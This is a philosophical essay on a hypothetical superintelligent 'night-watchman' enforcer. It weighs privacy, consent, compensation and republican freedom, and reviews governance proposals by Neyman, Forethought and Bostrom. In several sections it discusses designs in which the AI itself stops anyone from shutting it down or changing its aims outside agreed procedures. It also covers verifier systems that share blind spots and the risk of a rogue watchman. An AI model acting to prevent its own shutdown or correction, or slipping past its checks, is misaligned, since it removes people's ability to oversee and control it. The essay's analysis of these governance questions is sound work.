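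Kamm's argument is in one respect more useful for designing an enforcer than for proving a moral theory. Even if it would be better for people to be inviolable, that doesn't prove that they are. But the people who build an enforcer decide what it may do, so they can give everyone at least a practical version of inviolability. They then have to choose between limiting what the enforcer itself may do to people and giving it the goal of stopping others from violating them. People who fear the enforcer more than they fear burglars would presumably want it limited, while someone held captive in a cellar would want it to search for them.

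### Watching someone for her own protection

Suppose instead that the intruder is after Ben himself, and Ben still refuses the camera. The objection about sacrificing one person for another no longer applies, because Ben would both bear the burden and get the benefit, like the man at the dentist. The minimising enforcer again prefers −1 to −100 and installs the camera.

Nozick admits that a ban on sacrificing people for others doesn't by itself rule out using force on someone for his own good. He thinks ruling that out requires the further idea that each person has his own life to lead. On his view, Ben may run the risk if he wants to. So an enforcer that minimises violations is paternalistic, even though people proposed a night watchman partly to avoid paternalism.

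His view helps less when the person in danger can't agree or refuse. A captive would obviously want someone to find her, and her captor, as an aggressor, has little ground to object. But most of the cellars the enforcer searches to find her will belong to people like Ben.

Nozick thinks the case for nonaggression is, if anything, stronger between individuals than between nations, because an individual doesn't contain other individuals whom outsiders might legitimately protect. A house, like a nation, often does contain such people, so his argument supports putting a person's boundary before that of a house, as Gilman's distinction suggested.

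### Consent to surveillance

The enforcer could avoid all this by watching only people who agree to it. Nozick thinks you can let others do anything to you unless you have promised a third party not to allow it, so a householder could give up her privacy completely. He rejects Locke's restriction that you can't let someone do to you what you have no right to do to yourself, which rules out letting another person kill you.

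She has to know what she is agreeing to, though. Nozick says you use someone as a means if she would refuse to deal with you once she knew your purposes. Suppose she accepts a camera to protect herself from burglars, and the enforcer also uses the recordings to predict which of her friends might turn violent. If she would have refused the camera had she known this, her consent doesn't cover that use.

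The enforcer also cannot infer consent from people staying where they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about social contract theories, questioning how much of what we normally do to people they have agreed to, even implicitly. A citizen who dislikes her country's laws can sometimes move abroad, but nobody can move away from an enforcer that covers the whole planet.

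Even if 99.9% of a billion households agreed, a million would refuse. The enforcer could respect their choice and withdraw its protection, as Nozick's ultraminimal state protects only those who buy a policy. This is fair to a hermit who would rather risk a burglary than have a camera in her cabin. It doesn't work for the man with the pathogen, because he doesn't need protecting and his victims never agreed to the risk. He is also more likely than most people to refuse, so the million households would probably pose far more than their share of the danger.

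### Compensation

If people won't consent, the enforcer could watch them anyway and pay them for it. In chapter 4, Nozick asks why we shouldn't allow every boundary crossing as long as the victim is fully compensated. One of his answers is that people would fear some crossings even if they knew they would be compensated. Someone who envied a neighbour for collecting $2,000 in damages for a broken arm would still jump at every noise if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month," and promised him the same amount if he did.

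Not every boundary crossing causes fear when people expect compensation. Nozick wouldn't spend a month in fear that someone might take his car and fully compensate him for the inconvenience. Surveillance might or might not cause fear, but he notes that people may also fear humiliation, shame and embarrassment even when they know they will be compensated. Keeping crossings secret doesn't prevent this fear, because people who know the system allows them will still worry.

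Nozick's treatment of risk offers the enforcer a better model. Many people with epilepsy could drive all their lives without hurting anyone. If others forbid them to drive for the sake of safety, Nozick thinks those others must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. This "principle of compensation" covers important activities that almost everyone does but that are especially dangerous when certain people do them, so it doesn't entitle anyone to payment for giving up a game of Russian roulette played on others. The compensation differs from an ordinary fee for crossing a boundary because you may have the right to forbid the activity only if you compensate the person, and you owe him only for the ways the ban leaves him worse off than people normally are.

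To apply this to homes, the enforcer would have to treat having an unobserved spare room as a risky activity. It could then forbid everybody to have one and compensate them for the disadvantage. The principle protects people most when the enforcer singles them out. But if the enforcer watches everyone equally, nobody is worse off than people normally are, so it might owe them nothing.

Compensating people for the surveillance may also cost more than the surveillance is worth. Nozick says that if a restriction costs the restricted people more than it benefits the others, the others won't be willing to pay for it, so it won't happen. With one attempt a year for every 10,000 households and an average harm of €1 million (another invented figure), complete prevention is worth €100 a year to each household. If the average household would need more than €100 a year in compensation, the scheme fails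 this test. A pathogen that could kill millions would change the calculation, but it would justify checks for pathogens, not necessarily cameras that also detect burglars.

The principle may work better as a substitute for watching. The enforcer could restrict the sale of equipment for growing dangerous microbes and give hobbyists free use of a supervised laboratory, much as the driver with epilepsy gets taxis. Fewer spare rooms could then contain a pathogen, and nobody would have to look inside them to achieve this. The restriction wouldn't stop someone who builds the equipment himself.

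Nozick's defence of the state needs a principle whose details he hasn't worked out, and he admits that he isn't completely comfortable using it. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that this defence fails at every step. An enforcer that justified its surveillance in the same way would have to answer Warren's objections too.

### Observation too slight to count

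The enforcer needs some threshold for what counts as a violation anyway, and a brief look or a silent alarm may fall below it. Libertarians face the same problem with tiny harms and risks. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* gives the examples of very mildly toxic pollution and the risk from planes flying overhead. If everyone had a powerful right against even these, hardly anyone would be free to do anything. Sobel examines the most sophisticated attempts to solve this problem while keeping libertarian self-ownership and finds all of them significantly flawed.

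One attempt that Nozick discusses is a threshold for expected harm. If an act has probability $p$ of causing harm $H$, it violates the victim's rights when

$$p \times H \geq T.$$

If $T$ is set at the harm done by the least serious act that certainly violates a right, it will be practically zero, because the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny or a pin is a violation. Almost any risk would then count as a violation too. Nozick doubts that the tradition has a principled way to set $T$ higher.

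If stealing a pin violates Ben's boundary, it is hard to see why putting a camera in his cellar wouldn't. The enforcer could treat both as too slight to count, but then it would no longer be promising to prevent every theft. Setting separate thresholds for theft and observation would require a reason why a small loss of privacy matters less than a small loss of property, and most people would rather lose a pin than have a camera in their cellar.

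Small violations also accumulate. Nozick points out that many acts can together create a serious danger even when each is too unlikely to hurt anyone to cause fear. One look into Ben's cellar may be trivial, but a look every minute for a year adds up to about half a million looks. Nozick thinks banning every such act would be too strict, and that choosing which ones to permit seems to require some central authority. The enforcer would be the obvious authority, and it would then decide how much of its own watching to allow.

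## Privacy and freedom under a watcher that never abuses its power

Suppose the enforcer uses that authority faultlessly. It sees into every house, tells nobody what it sees and acts only to stop violations. Ben still has a camera in his cellar, but no neighbour, official or blackmailer will ever look at the pictures. Most complaints about surveillance are about leaks and abuse, so they don't apply to this enforcer. Any complaint Ben still has must be about the watching itself or the power behind it.

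### Access and control

Philosophers mostly define privacy in one of two ways. On a control account, you have privacy as long as you decide who can learn things about you, while on an access account, you lose it only when someone learns them. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) argues that the choice between these definitions has mattered more since 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting phone and internet data in bulk. If privacy is control, the agencies invaded the privacy of everyone whose data they collected, but if it is access, they invaded only that of the people whose data an analyst read.

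Macnish defends the access account with a story in which he leaves his diary in a coffee shop and comes back half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. She tells him, truthfully, that she was keeping it safe and hasn't opened it. He had no control over the diary for thirty minutes, but he doesn't think he lost any privacy. In another version, she hasn't read it either, but she pretends she has and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. His privacy is still intact, yet he is worse off than if she had read the diary out of curiosity and done nothing with it.

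Julie Inness, whom Macnish considers the most thorough defender of the control account, gives an example that supports the opposite view. A woman notices a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed before he can see her. Inness thinks he has invaded her privacy because she has to hide in a place that ought to be under her control. Macnish answers that the man did invade a private space by looking into the room, but having to hide is a separate wrong.

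On the control account, a householder who refuses the enforcer loses privacy as soon as it can look, even if it never looks. This is close to Lakin's idea of exclusive read privileges. On the access account, she loses privacy only if somebody learns something, so it matters whether the enforcer counts as somebody.

Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, sidesteps the dispute by speaking of "control privacy" and "access privacy" and asking which losses are bad. He imagines an unrealistically benevolent democracy that collects huge amounts of data on its citizens. Nobody can leak the data or look at it illicitly, and the state uses it only to enforce laws justly, with safeguards that remove any risk of later misuse. Königs thinks we should welcome this, because it makes people safer with no obvious downside. He admits that the idea still makes him uneasy, but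 suggests that such feelings come from experience with real surveillance, which never meets these conditions.

Königs doesn't regard the loss of control privacy as an independent reason to object, but he does think access is objectionable in itself. His example of a benevolent state therefore can't justify an enforcer that examines everything it collects, unless examination by a machine doesn't count as access.

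### A computer that understands what it reads

In *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, the American judge Richard Posner (2005) defended the Defense Department's electronic collection of vast amounts of personal data. Computers first sift the data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might have intelligence value. Posner argued that this sifting can't invade privacy, because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it protects privacy by keeping intelligence officers from reading most of the data.

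The law professor Daniel Solove replied, in a post now on TeachPrivacy, that the same argument would allow the government to put cameras in every home as long as only computers watched. He complained that Posner ignored the power this would give the government, the potential for abuse and the chilling effect on what people say. He also found the argument hard to reconcile with Posner's own opinion in a 2004 case about medical records, where Posner wrote that disclosing a patient's record would invade her privacy even if nobody could identify her from it. The two positions are compatible if her privacy is invaded because a human being reads about her body. In that case, whether a reader invades her privacy depends on what kind of mind the reader has.

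Posner argued that computer searches don't invade privacy because computers aren't sentient. Königs, following a later work by Macnish, gives a different reason, that computers lack "semantic understanding". Both reasons apply to the computers Posner discussed, which matched strings of characters such as phone numbers. But an enforcer has to understand what it sees to tell a guest from a burglar, or a wife who has changed her mind from one who is frightened. It would understand a diary at least as well as the stranger in the coffee shop, so Königs's reason doesn't apply to it. Posner's might, if the enforcer has no experiences.

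People keep things from others partly because others judge them and act on those judgments. An unconscious enforcer does both, since it decides whether Ben is dangerous and can lock his door. It is therefore hard to accept that only sentient observers can reduce privacy, which would mean the enforcer could read every diary on Earth without anyone losing privacy. On an access account that includes any observer able to judge people and act on its judgments, everyone loses all their privacy from the enforcer, even though it never tells anyone anything.

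People watched by the enforcer still keep their privacy from each other, and may have more of it than before. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness hasn't lost her privacy from her colleagues, and an enforcer that stops voyeurs and burglars would protect Ben from more people than his curtains do. The enforcer is like a doctor who knows everything about everyone, except that nobody chose it and nobody can switch to another.

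Macnish also explains why losing control of an unread diary is frightening. While the owner has it, he decides whether to reveal its contents, and any gain or loss is his. Once a stranger has it, she decides, and if she sold his secrets, she would collect the money and he would bear the loss. It is rational for him to behave as if she had already read it. With the camera in the cellar, Ben bears the loss, Anna benefits and the enforcer decides. Macnish compares this arrangement to a judge settling a dispute between two other people, which is less worrying because the judge has nothing to gain. But if Ben can't check that the enforcer has nothing to gain, he has the same reason as the diary's owner to assume the worst.

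### How people behave under surveillance

In most of the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) found that people minded being watched by a machine more than by a human. Posner's argument might lead one to expect the opposite.

In the first, 107 Americans recalled one occasion when a person had monitored and evaluated them and one when an AI had. They rated their autonomy lower under the AI (2.81 on a seven-point scale) than under the person (3.32). They also had a stronger desire to resist the AI, for example by avoiding it or trying to game it (3.54 against 2.93).

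The second experiment took place on Zoom with 157 students. Groups came up with themes for an amusement park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone on attractions for the park. Those under the supposed AI produced 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for those under the assistant. When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 30.9% of the AI group criticised the surveillance, but 6.6% of the other group did.

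In that experiment, the assistant had spoken to the students and then left, whereas the feed sent text and stayed. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a third experiment with 117 participants, and the gap shrank but didn't disappear. Participants averaged 6.18 ideas under the AI and 7.74 under the human. Seven of 60 criticised the AI, and none of 57 criticised the human. People in the AI group again felt less autonomous. That feeling statistically accounted for their criticism but not for their lower output, so it isn't clear why they produced fewer ideas.

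The fourth experiment suggests that the purpose of surveillance matters more than who carries it out. In it, 814 people imagined working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed a sample of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under the algorithm (2.49) than under the person (2.85). When it was to give them feedback for their development, the difference disappeared, and they expected more autonomy under both (3.18 for the algorithm and 3.03 for the person). An enforcer can't easily use this remedy because, although it might warn Ben that he is about to do something forbidden, it watches him to find out whether to stop him.

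These results don't show how people would react to a superintelligent watcher. Schlund and Zitek suspect that people feel constrained by an algorithm because they expect it to misread them. They quote a student who said that she tries to "become like a mannequin" when software monitors her exams. An enforcer that reliably understood context would remove that reason to feel constrained, once people trusted it. The experiments also had no group that worked unobserved, so they compare one kind of watcher with another but don't measure the effect of being watched by either.

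Other research is more mixed. Raveendhran and Fast (2021) proposed that tracking feels less unpleasant when people believe no human is involved. According to Schlund and Zitek, the pair's experiments found that people were more willing to accept devices such as smart badges when an algorithm rather than a person gave feedback. The settings were closer to personal development than to evaluation, which fits the fourth experiment.

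A more recent survey, *AI Eyes on the Road* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), asked a similar question about traffic cameras and analysed 601 responses from China, Europe and the United States. In all three regions, people preferred conventional cameras with human operators to cameras with AI. Their least preferred option was an AI system that also showed offenders' faces and names on roadside screens. Chinese respondents accepted both AI systems more readily than Europeans or Americans did. Because the AI not only replaced the operators but also detected rule violations and picked out information about the people involved, respondents may have objected to those added functions rather than to the machine. The enforcer imagined here tells no one what it sees, so it would at least avoid the public display that respondents disliked most.

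Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025), in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, studied how people behave under a machine's supervision. Participants in the lab privately saw the result of a random draw and reported it, and higher reported numbers earned more money. Either a human or a machine might then check the report, with a substantial fine for a false one. The experimenters explained the checking rules fully to some participants and left them vague for others. People cheated about as much under the machine as under the human when the rules were clear, but more under the machine when the rules were vague. With vague rules, fewer people under the machine exaggerated a little, and more were either completely honest or claimed the maximum.

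This is a reason for an enforcer to publish its rules. An enforcer that watches but never explains itself could reduce petty offences but increase serious ones. However, people in the experiment knew that a lie might escape detection, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to a world where nobody gets away with anything.

Surveillance can also affect people without their noticing. In an experiment that Neuroscience News describes, 24 people who knew they were on CCTV and 30 who were not on camera had to detect faces that a visual trick temporarily kept out of awareness. Those on camera detected the faces almost a second faster, according to The Psychologist, although they thought the camera hadn't affected their performance and their anxiety hadn't changed. The groups were small, and spotting faces quickly isn't obviously a harm. But the enforcer can't prevent effects like this by never misusing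 what it sees.

The enforcer could avoid chilling anyone's speech by keeping its existence secret, but then it couldn't ask for anyone's consent, and nobody could object to it.

### The kindly master

A watcher might also take away people's freedom, even if it never interferes with them and they behave as before. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues for this with the example of a slave who has a kindly master. The master could punish or sell him at any time but never does, so the slave spends his days as he likes. If freedom is non-interference, meaning that others don't obstruct or intrude on you, the slave is free. Pettit thinks he plainly isn't, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him.

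In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit calls this condition domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. An enforcer that can overpower anybody has more capacity to interfere than any slaveholder had, so whether it dominates people depends on whether its power is arbitrary.

Pettit's definition also counts in the enforcer's favour. A wife whose husband could beat her without consequences lives at his mercy, even if he would never touch her. If an enforcer would reliably stop him, he no longer has that power. Republican thinkers, including Pettit, have always wanted the law to protect people from private masters and worried that the state might become a master itself. An enforcer would free people from many private masters but might become a far more powerful one.

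On Pettit's 1997 account, power isn't arbitrary if something forces its holder to track the interests and opinions of the people subject to it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he puts more weight on those people's control over the power. Suppose you want to drink less, so you give a friend the key to your drinks cupboard and tell her to return it only with a day's notice. If she refuses to hand it over tonight, she interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because she does it on your terms.

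A householder who invites the enforcer in and can dismiss it at a day's notice is in the same position, but someone who never invited it is not. People can't individually dismiss a state, so Pettit argues that citizens should have an equal share in controlling it. An enforcer that happens to care about everybody's interests, but isn't forced to, would still be a kindly master.

### The probability of interference

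Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who both defend freedom as non-interference, replied in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008) that freedom depends on how likely interference is. Kramer imagines a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his community easily, but who has no wish to and goes off to live alone. If the giant is extremely unlikely to bother anyone, Kramer sees no reason to say that the giant makes them appreciably less free.

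Carter and Kramer can still explain why most people with a master are unfree. A slave usually has to flatter his master to avoid punishment. He can speak his mind, and he can go unpunished, but he can't do both, so he has lost a combination of options even if nobody ever hits him. The enforcer in this section doesn't demand flattery. People can insult it and still do everything they could do before, except violate boundaries, so on this view it takes away very little of their freedom and may add a good deal.

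That verdict depends on the enforcer never making mistakes. With the invented figures from earlier, an enforcer that raises a false alarm about a household on one day in a million gives each household about a 3% chance of at least one mistaken intervention in 80 years. Without any enforcer, the chance of an attempted violation in that time would be about 0.8%. A knock on the door is much milder than a stabbing, so the enforcer could still be worth having, but someone who cares about probabilities has to weigh the two risks against each other.

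Pettit thinks the probability view makes freedom too easy to get. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), he argues that if only the likelihood of interference matters, someone who depends on another person's goodwill could become free by charming that person. Carter and Kramer would reply that this doesn't free him, because he can't stop being charming without risking interference. But their reply doesn't cover a master who needs no charming, and the two sides disagree about that case. Kramer would be satisfied with sufficiently strong evidence that the enforcer will never want to abuse its power, while Pettit would ask what happens if it does.

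### An enforcer that cannot exceed its remit

An enforcer might be unable, and not just unwilling, to do anything outside its remit. Such an enforcer couldn't interfere arbitrarily and so wouldn't dominate anyone, at least if people control its remit.

But "will not" is hard to distinguish from "cannot" in software, because an AI's goals and its limits may be parts of the same program. A human master's will is separate from the laws or locked doors that can restrain him. One way to tell the two apart in an AI is to ask whether anything would stop the enforcer if its goals changed overnight. If other systems would block it, or if it physically lacked the means, it cannot exceed its remit. If nothing would stop it, its good behaviour depends on its goals, just as the kindly master's depends on his mood.

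A mathematical proof that the program never exceeds its remit helps only partly. The proof covers only the checked version of the program, running on hardware that works as the proof assumes. Anyone who can replace the program can also change its remit, so the power to interfere now lies with whoever controls the updates.

Thomas Simpson makes a general version of this point in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). He argues that any group strong enough to keep a ruler in check is also strong enough to interfere with individuals, and that only another group with the same power could keep it in check. If Simpson is right, no arrangement removes all unchecked power. A council that can shut down the enforcer can leave everyone unprotected, but if nobody can shut down the enforcer, its power over everyone is unchecked.

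A republican can answer that a crowd that must first organise itself has less power over anyone than a master who can act immediately. Domination is then a matter of degree, and it depends on how many people must agree before anyone can misuse the enforcer, how different their interests are and how long agreement would take. Kramer also has reason to care about these factors, because they affect how probable abuse is.

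### Guarantees of a narrow remit

Even the enforcer's supporters don't think good intentions are enough. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the enforcer would uphold only the narrow universal code. It thinks we shouldn't trust any government with such power at present, because technology for finding terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits, and cites work on structured transparency for a sketch of the idea.

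Part of the enforcer's job will always look political. Forethought's watchman has to detect attempts to remove its ability to monitor and enforce, and Neyman's has to stop anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims outside the agreed procedures. The enforcer must therefore distinguish people who campaign for its abolition from people who plan to sabotage it. The two groups may well read the same books and attend the same meetings, so its critics would presumably be among the people it watches most closely.

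An enforcer that always follows its code may also be enforcing a bad one. Königs worries less about privacy than about surveillance that enforces illegitimate laws. A democracy may decay, its punishments may be excessive, and even its ordinary procedures fall short of the standards set out in theories of democratic legitimacy. Human police miss many breaches of bad laws, which lets people live in forbidden ways until the law changes. A faultless enforcer would prevent this. Its code would contain fewer rules than a state's, but would still need answers to contested questions, such as when a fetus acquires a boundary of its own.

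### Changing the code

Somebody therefore has to be able to change the code. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update its watchmen, perhaps after a vote by everyone. It warns that rogue actors can rewrite the rules if updates are too easy, and that a bad rule may block moral progress forever if they are too hard. Updates will eventually stop reaching some settlements in space, because the expansion of the universe will carry them too far away.

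Forethought suggests that the watchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies have drifted so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach another. Most lives might come after that point and so be free of surveillance, though nobody would then prevent astronomical suffering within a galaxy. People on one planet never drift apart this way, so an enforcer on Earth would need another reason to stop.

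In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that changing the watchman's duties or retiring it should require a consensus of the world's major powers. He argues that the rules shouldn't name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter in a hundred years. He compares naming them to having an important old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power today.

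Requiring consensus makes it hard for one government to capture the watchman, but it also gives every major power a veto. If a flaw in the code benefited one of these powers, that power could block the repair. Citizens of small countries would have no say. By Pettit's standard of equally shared control, the watchman might answer to an American or Chinese citizen but would still be a kindly master to a Uruguayan.

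The code will also be ambiguous in places. Neyman suggests that a group of people could interpret it, as courts do, or that the watchman could simulate a panel and do whatever the panel would agree on. The second method is faster, but the watchman would then be working out the limits of its own power.

### Dividing the enforcer

Neyman also considers splitting the watchman into separate systems. One would decide how to keep the peace, another would verify that the decision is within the watchman's remit, and a third would carry it out. If the first system makes an improper proposal in one of every 10,000 decisions, and the verifier independently misses one in 10,000 improper proposals, an improper action gets through only once in 100 million decisions. But if a company builds both systems from the same model, they may share the same blind spots, and the verifier might approve nearly every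 mistake. Splitting the watchman also restrains only what it does, since at least one of the systems must still see into the houses.

A failure matters more for an enforcer than for most machines. Dalrymple's singleton by definition has no rival that could stop it, so if it misreads its goal even once, the damage might be permanent.

Having several enforcers reduces this danger but creates another. Forethought points out that if all its watchmen were identical, one bug would affect every settled star system at once. If their designs differed, at least one would be more likely to be flawed, and a single rogue system might be able to destroy everything within its reach.

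Suppose there are 100 star systems and each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With identical watchmen, there is a 1% chance that all 100 fail and a 99% chance that none do. With 100 independent designs, it is practically impossible for all of them to fail, but the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

On average, one watchman in the hundred fails, whether their designs are diverse or identical. Diversity is better if the fear is that all of humanity will end up under defective watchmen. If one failure can destroy the universe, identical watchmen are far safer, provided the designers can make the shared design good enough.

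On Earth, Neyman imagines an American watchman and a Chinese one overseeing each other, perhaps with the Chinese system responsible for the United States and its allies and the American system for everyone else. He leaves open what happens when they disagree, for example about an invasion of Taiwan. A commenter on his post would rather give each watchman its own territory and let people move freely between them. People could then leave a watchman they disliked, which would restore some of the control that Pettit's drinker has over his key. But someone with a pathogen could also move to wherever surveillance is weakest. The commenter accepts some laxity as a safeguard against global totalitarianism, but an enforcer that guarantees everyone's boundaries can't accept any.

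### Watching the watcher

The writer David Brin proposed in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that citizens should insist on watching the powerful in return, instead of trying to stop the powerful from watching them. The biologist and novelist Peter Watts agrees that people should look back, but argues in *Liquid Surveillance* that this isn't enough. Phone cameras may restrain the police in the street, but they don't show anyone what happens inside an intelligence agency, whose resources are vastly greater than any citizen's.

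The difference would be even larger with a superintelligence. People could publish a complete record of its reasoning and still need other AIs to help them understand it, and they would have to trust those AIs too. They also couldn't see everything the enforcer sees, because that includes the inside of every home. According to Watts, even Brin exempts the home from his transparent society. So citizens could inspect the enforcer's rules and actions, but to check whether it was right about what happened in Ben's cellar, they would have to look into the cellar themselves.

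Watts notes that Snowden was able to expose the American agencies because he was an insider with access to their secrets who, in Watts's telling, developed a conscience. Surveillance by human beings always depends on insiders. Königs cites an estimate that roughly one East German in thirty served the regime as an informer, and each of them could in principle have refused, warned a neighbour or talked to a journalist. An automated enforcer that does all the watching itself would lack this check because it doesn't need their cooperation. Its designers would have to replace the check deliberately, for example by giving outside inspectors access that the enforcer can't revoke.

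## Designs that reduce how much must be watched

The less an enforcer sees, the less there is for anyone to inspect, leak or abuse. How much it must see depends on the rule it enforces and on what people need to break that rule, so designers can try to change either. Most proposals reduce observation by not trying to prevent some violations. Those that try to prevent every violation tend to need a more powerful enforcer instead.

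### Guarding only against the gravest harms

Many of the threats to world peace that Neyman's watchman guards against are hard to hide. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives the example of Russia preparing to invade Poland. The watchman would tell Russia that the invasion was going to fail, and if Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Satellites can detect tanks gathering at a border, so the watchman would not need to monitor people's homes to do this.

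Detecting bioterrorism may take more than the "minimally intrusive" surveillance Neyman describes. He guesses that detection is "ultimately not that hard" but doesn't explain how the watchman would do it. If a terrorist can grow enough of a virus in a spare room, even the least intrusive surveillance that works might have to cover every spare room.

Other duties would require the watchman to monitor governments. Neyman wants it to prevent extortion between countries, and his example is the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Diplomats would probably make such a threat in private, so the watchman would have to listen to their talks. Neyman also wants it to prevent AI-enforced authoritarian rule from becoming permanent, which would be hard without knowing what governments are planning. Officials have a weaker claim to privacy at work than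 people have at home, but negotiators sometimes reach agreement only because they can speak in confidence.

The watchman would also block any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence, or audit the result, perhaps by overseeing the whole training process. In one variation, Neyman divides the work among several systems, so no single system would need to monitor everything. One might guard against biological threats, another against unsafe AI, and a third might negotiate between countries.

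This design does not try to prevent violations too small to threaten the peace. Someone held captive in a cellar would depend on the police to find her. The design also does not limit how much the police watch. A government with powerful AI of its own could put a camera in every home, and Neyman's watchman would have reason to object only if this helped make authoritarian rule permanent.

### A watchman in every star system

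Forethought derives its universal code from three ways in which a single star system could harm all the others:

- Settlers might race to grab resources and waste the energy of whole stars on faster probes. The code therefore protects property rights, and the watchman lets no probe leave unless it carries a copy of the watchman and obeys any rules against racing.
- Someone might destroy the universe, for example by triggering "vacuum decay", in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys all the particles it reaches. This may be physically impossible. Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder of about 25% that someone could do it deliberately.
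- A settlement might create astronomical amounts of suffering, and its neighbours couldn't step in if defence is much easier than attack across such distances.

To enforce the code, the watchman has to notice attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable its monitoring. Forethought thinks the watchman might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, as well as the creation of new superintelligences and the use of computing power. How far this reaches into private life depends partly on physics. If triggering vacuum decay takes a machine the size of a moon, the watchman can leave homes alone, but if a machine the size of a fridge is enough, it has to monitor them too. Forethought suggests delaying expansion into space until people better understand which dangers are real.

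The code could specify different levels of checking for different rules. If the watchmen collect taxes for public goods, it doesn't matter much that a few people evade them, so surveillance can be lax. Surveillance against vacuum decay can't be, because one miss could end everything. Forethought wants the expected number of failures over the whole future to be far below one, and it writes of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. Even a single billion galaxies with a million systems each would need $10^{15}$ watchmen. If "far below one" means 0.01, the probability that a given watchman ever fails must be below

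$$\frac{0.01}{10^{15}} = 10^{-17}.$$

That is ten million times smaller than the miss rate of one in ten billion calculated earlier for homes on Earth, and it applies to a watchman's whole working life rather than a single attempt. Nobody could confirm such a figure by testing. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software will make it achievable.

Some of the surveillance would be voluntary. People who trade with another star system could ask the watchmen to check that both sides keep the contract, and only those who asked would get this extra scrutiny. The watchmen could also be switched off in the far future, which would limit how many people ever live under one. That number would be smaller still if civilisation lay dormant for billions of years before then.

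In return, Forethought gives up on almost everything that happens within a settlement, including murder.

### Property in space

The AI Futures Project presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario mentions the nightwatchman only in passing, in its supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the material on space out of the main text because it worried that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Forethought says the idea of a nightwatchman is older and quotes a forum comment by Avi Parrack, who thought a science of intelligence could make such a system both capable and "verifiably restrained".

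An AI that protects property also protects whatever distribution of property it starts with. According to the post *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* (2026), the scenario's epilogue gives people permanent claims on resources in space, which they can sell. Those who are rich when powerful AI arrives could then buy up other people's galaxies. The post proposes instead to ban people from selling their share, pledging it as collateral or leasing it for a thousand years.

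That ban might be fairer, but it would require more surveillance. A watchman can see a probe leave a star system without knowing anything about its owner's private affairs, but to catch a disguised sale it would have to read contracts that both parties want to hide. The epilogue also includes a set of universal rights, which the post supports. A watchman that enforced those too would have to look inside settlements that Forethought's watchman could ignore.

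### A camera around every neck

Watching factories is enough only if the worst weapons can't be made without large ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't keep those things away from everybody, so they would have to watch what people did with them.

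Everyone would wear one of Bostrom's "freedom tags" around the neck. Software would interpret the tags' encrypted recordings as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who could question the wearer or send the police. People could take the tag off only where other sensors covered them. Bostrom estimated that if this cost about $140 per person per year, the world could watch everybody for less than 1% of its economic output. He called the system a "high-tech panopticon" and acknowledged that it could help a tyrant.

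Bostrom's system has roughly the same job as Forethought's watchman, which is to prevent catastrophes. But it watches as much as Dalrymple's singleton might, because in Bostrom's imagined world anybody could cause a catastrophe in a spare room. A narrow remit therefore doesn't ensure narrow surveillance. An officer watching for bombs would also see a parent beating a child and would have to decide whether to intervene. If officers ignored such violence, people would lose their privacy and still be unprotected from it, but intervening would widen the system's remit.

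### Watching materials instead of people

Nuclear bombs need uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can watch those materials without watching most people. *AI 2040* proposes monitoring the chips that train AI in a similar way. As Alexander describes it, only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the United States and China could jointly control the supply. Inspectors would trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, which each side could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the existing chips.

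If the enforcer missed 1.5% of burglars, its guarantee would fail within days. Missing 1.5% of chips is less serious because training a dangerous AI takes a great many of them. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using its hidden chips for a secret military AI would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The delay can't last forever, though. Suppose better algorithms double what a chip can do every two years (an invented rate). After 12 years, the hidden chips could do

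$$0.015 \times 2^{6} = 0.96$$

times as much as all the chips could do at the start. Alexander concedes that once an ordinary academic laboratory has enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, this kind of agreement becomes impossible, and that preventing this entirely might take measures that seem authoritarian. The plan is to finish the necessary safety research first.

*AI 2040* also confines AI-assisted industrial growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor heavily. People inside a zone have little privacy, but people elsewhere keep theirs. This works as long as the dangerous machinery needs a zone to operate.

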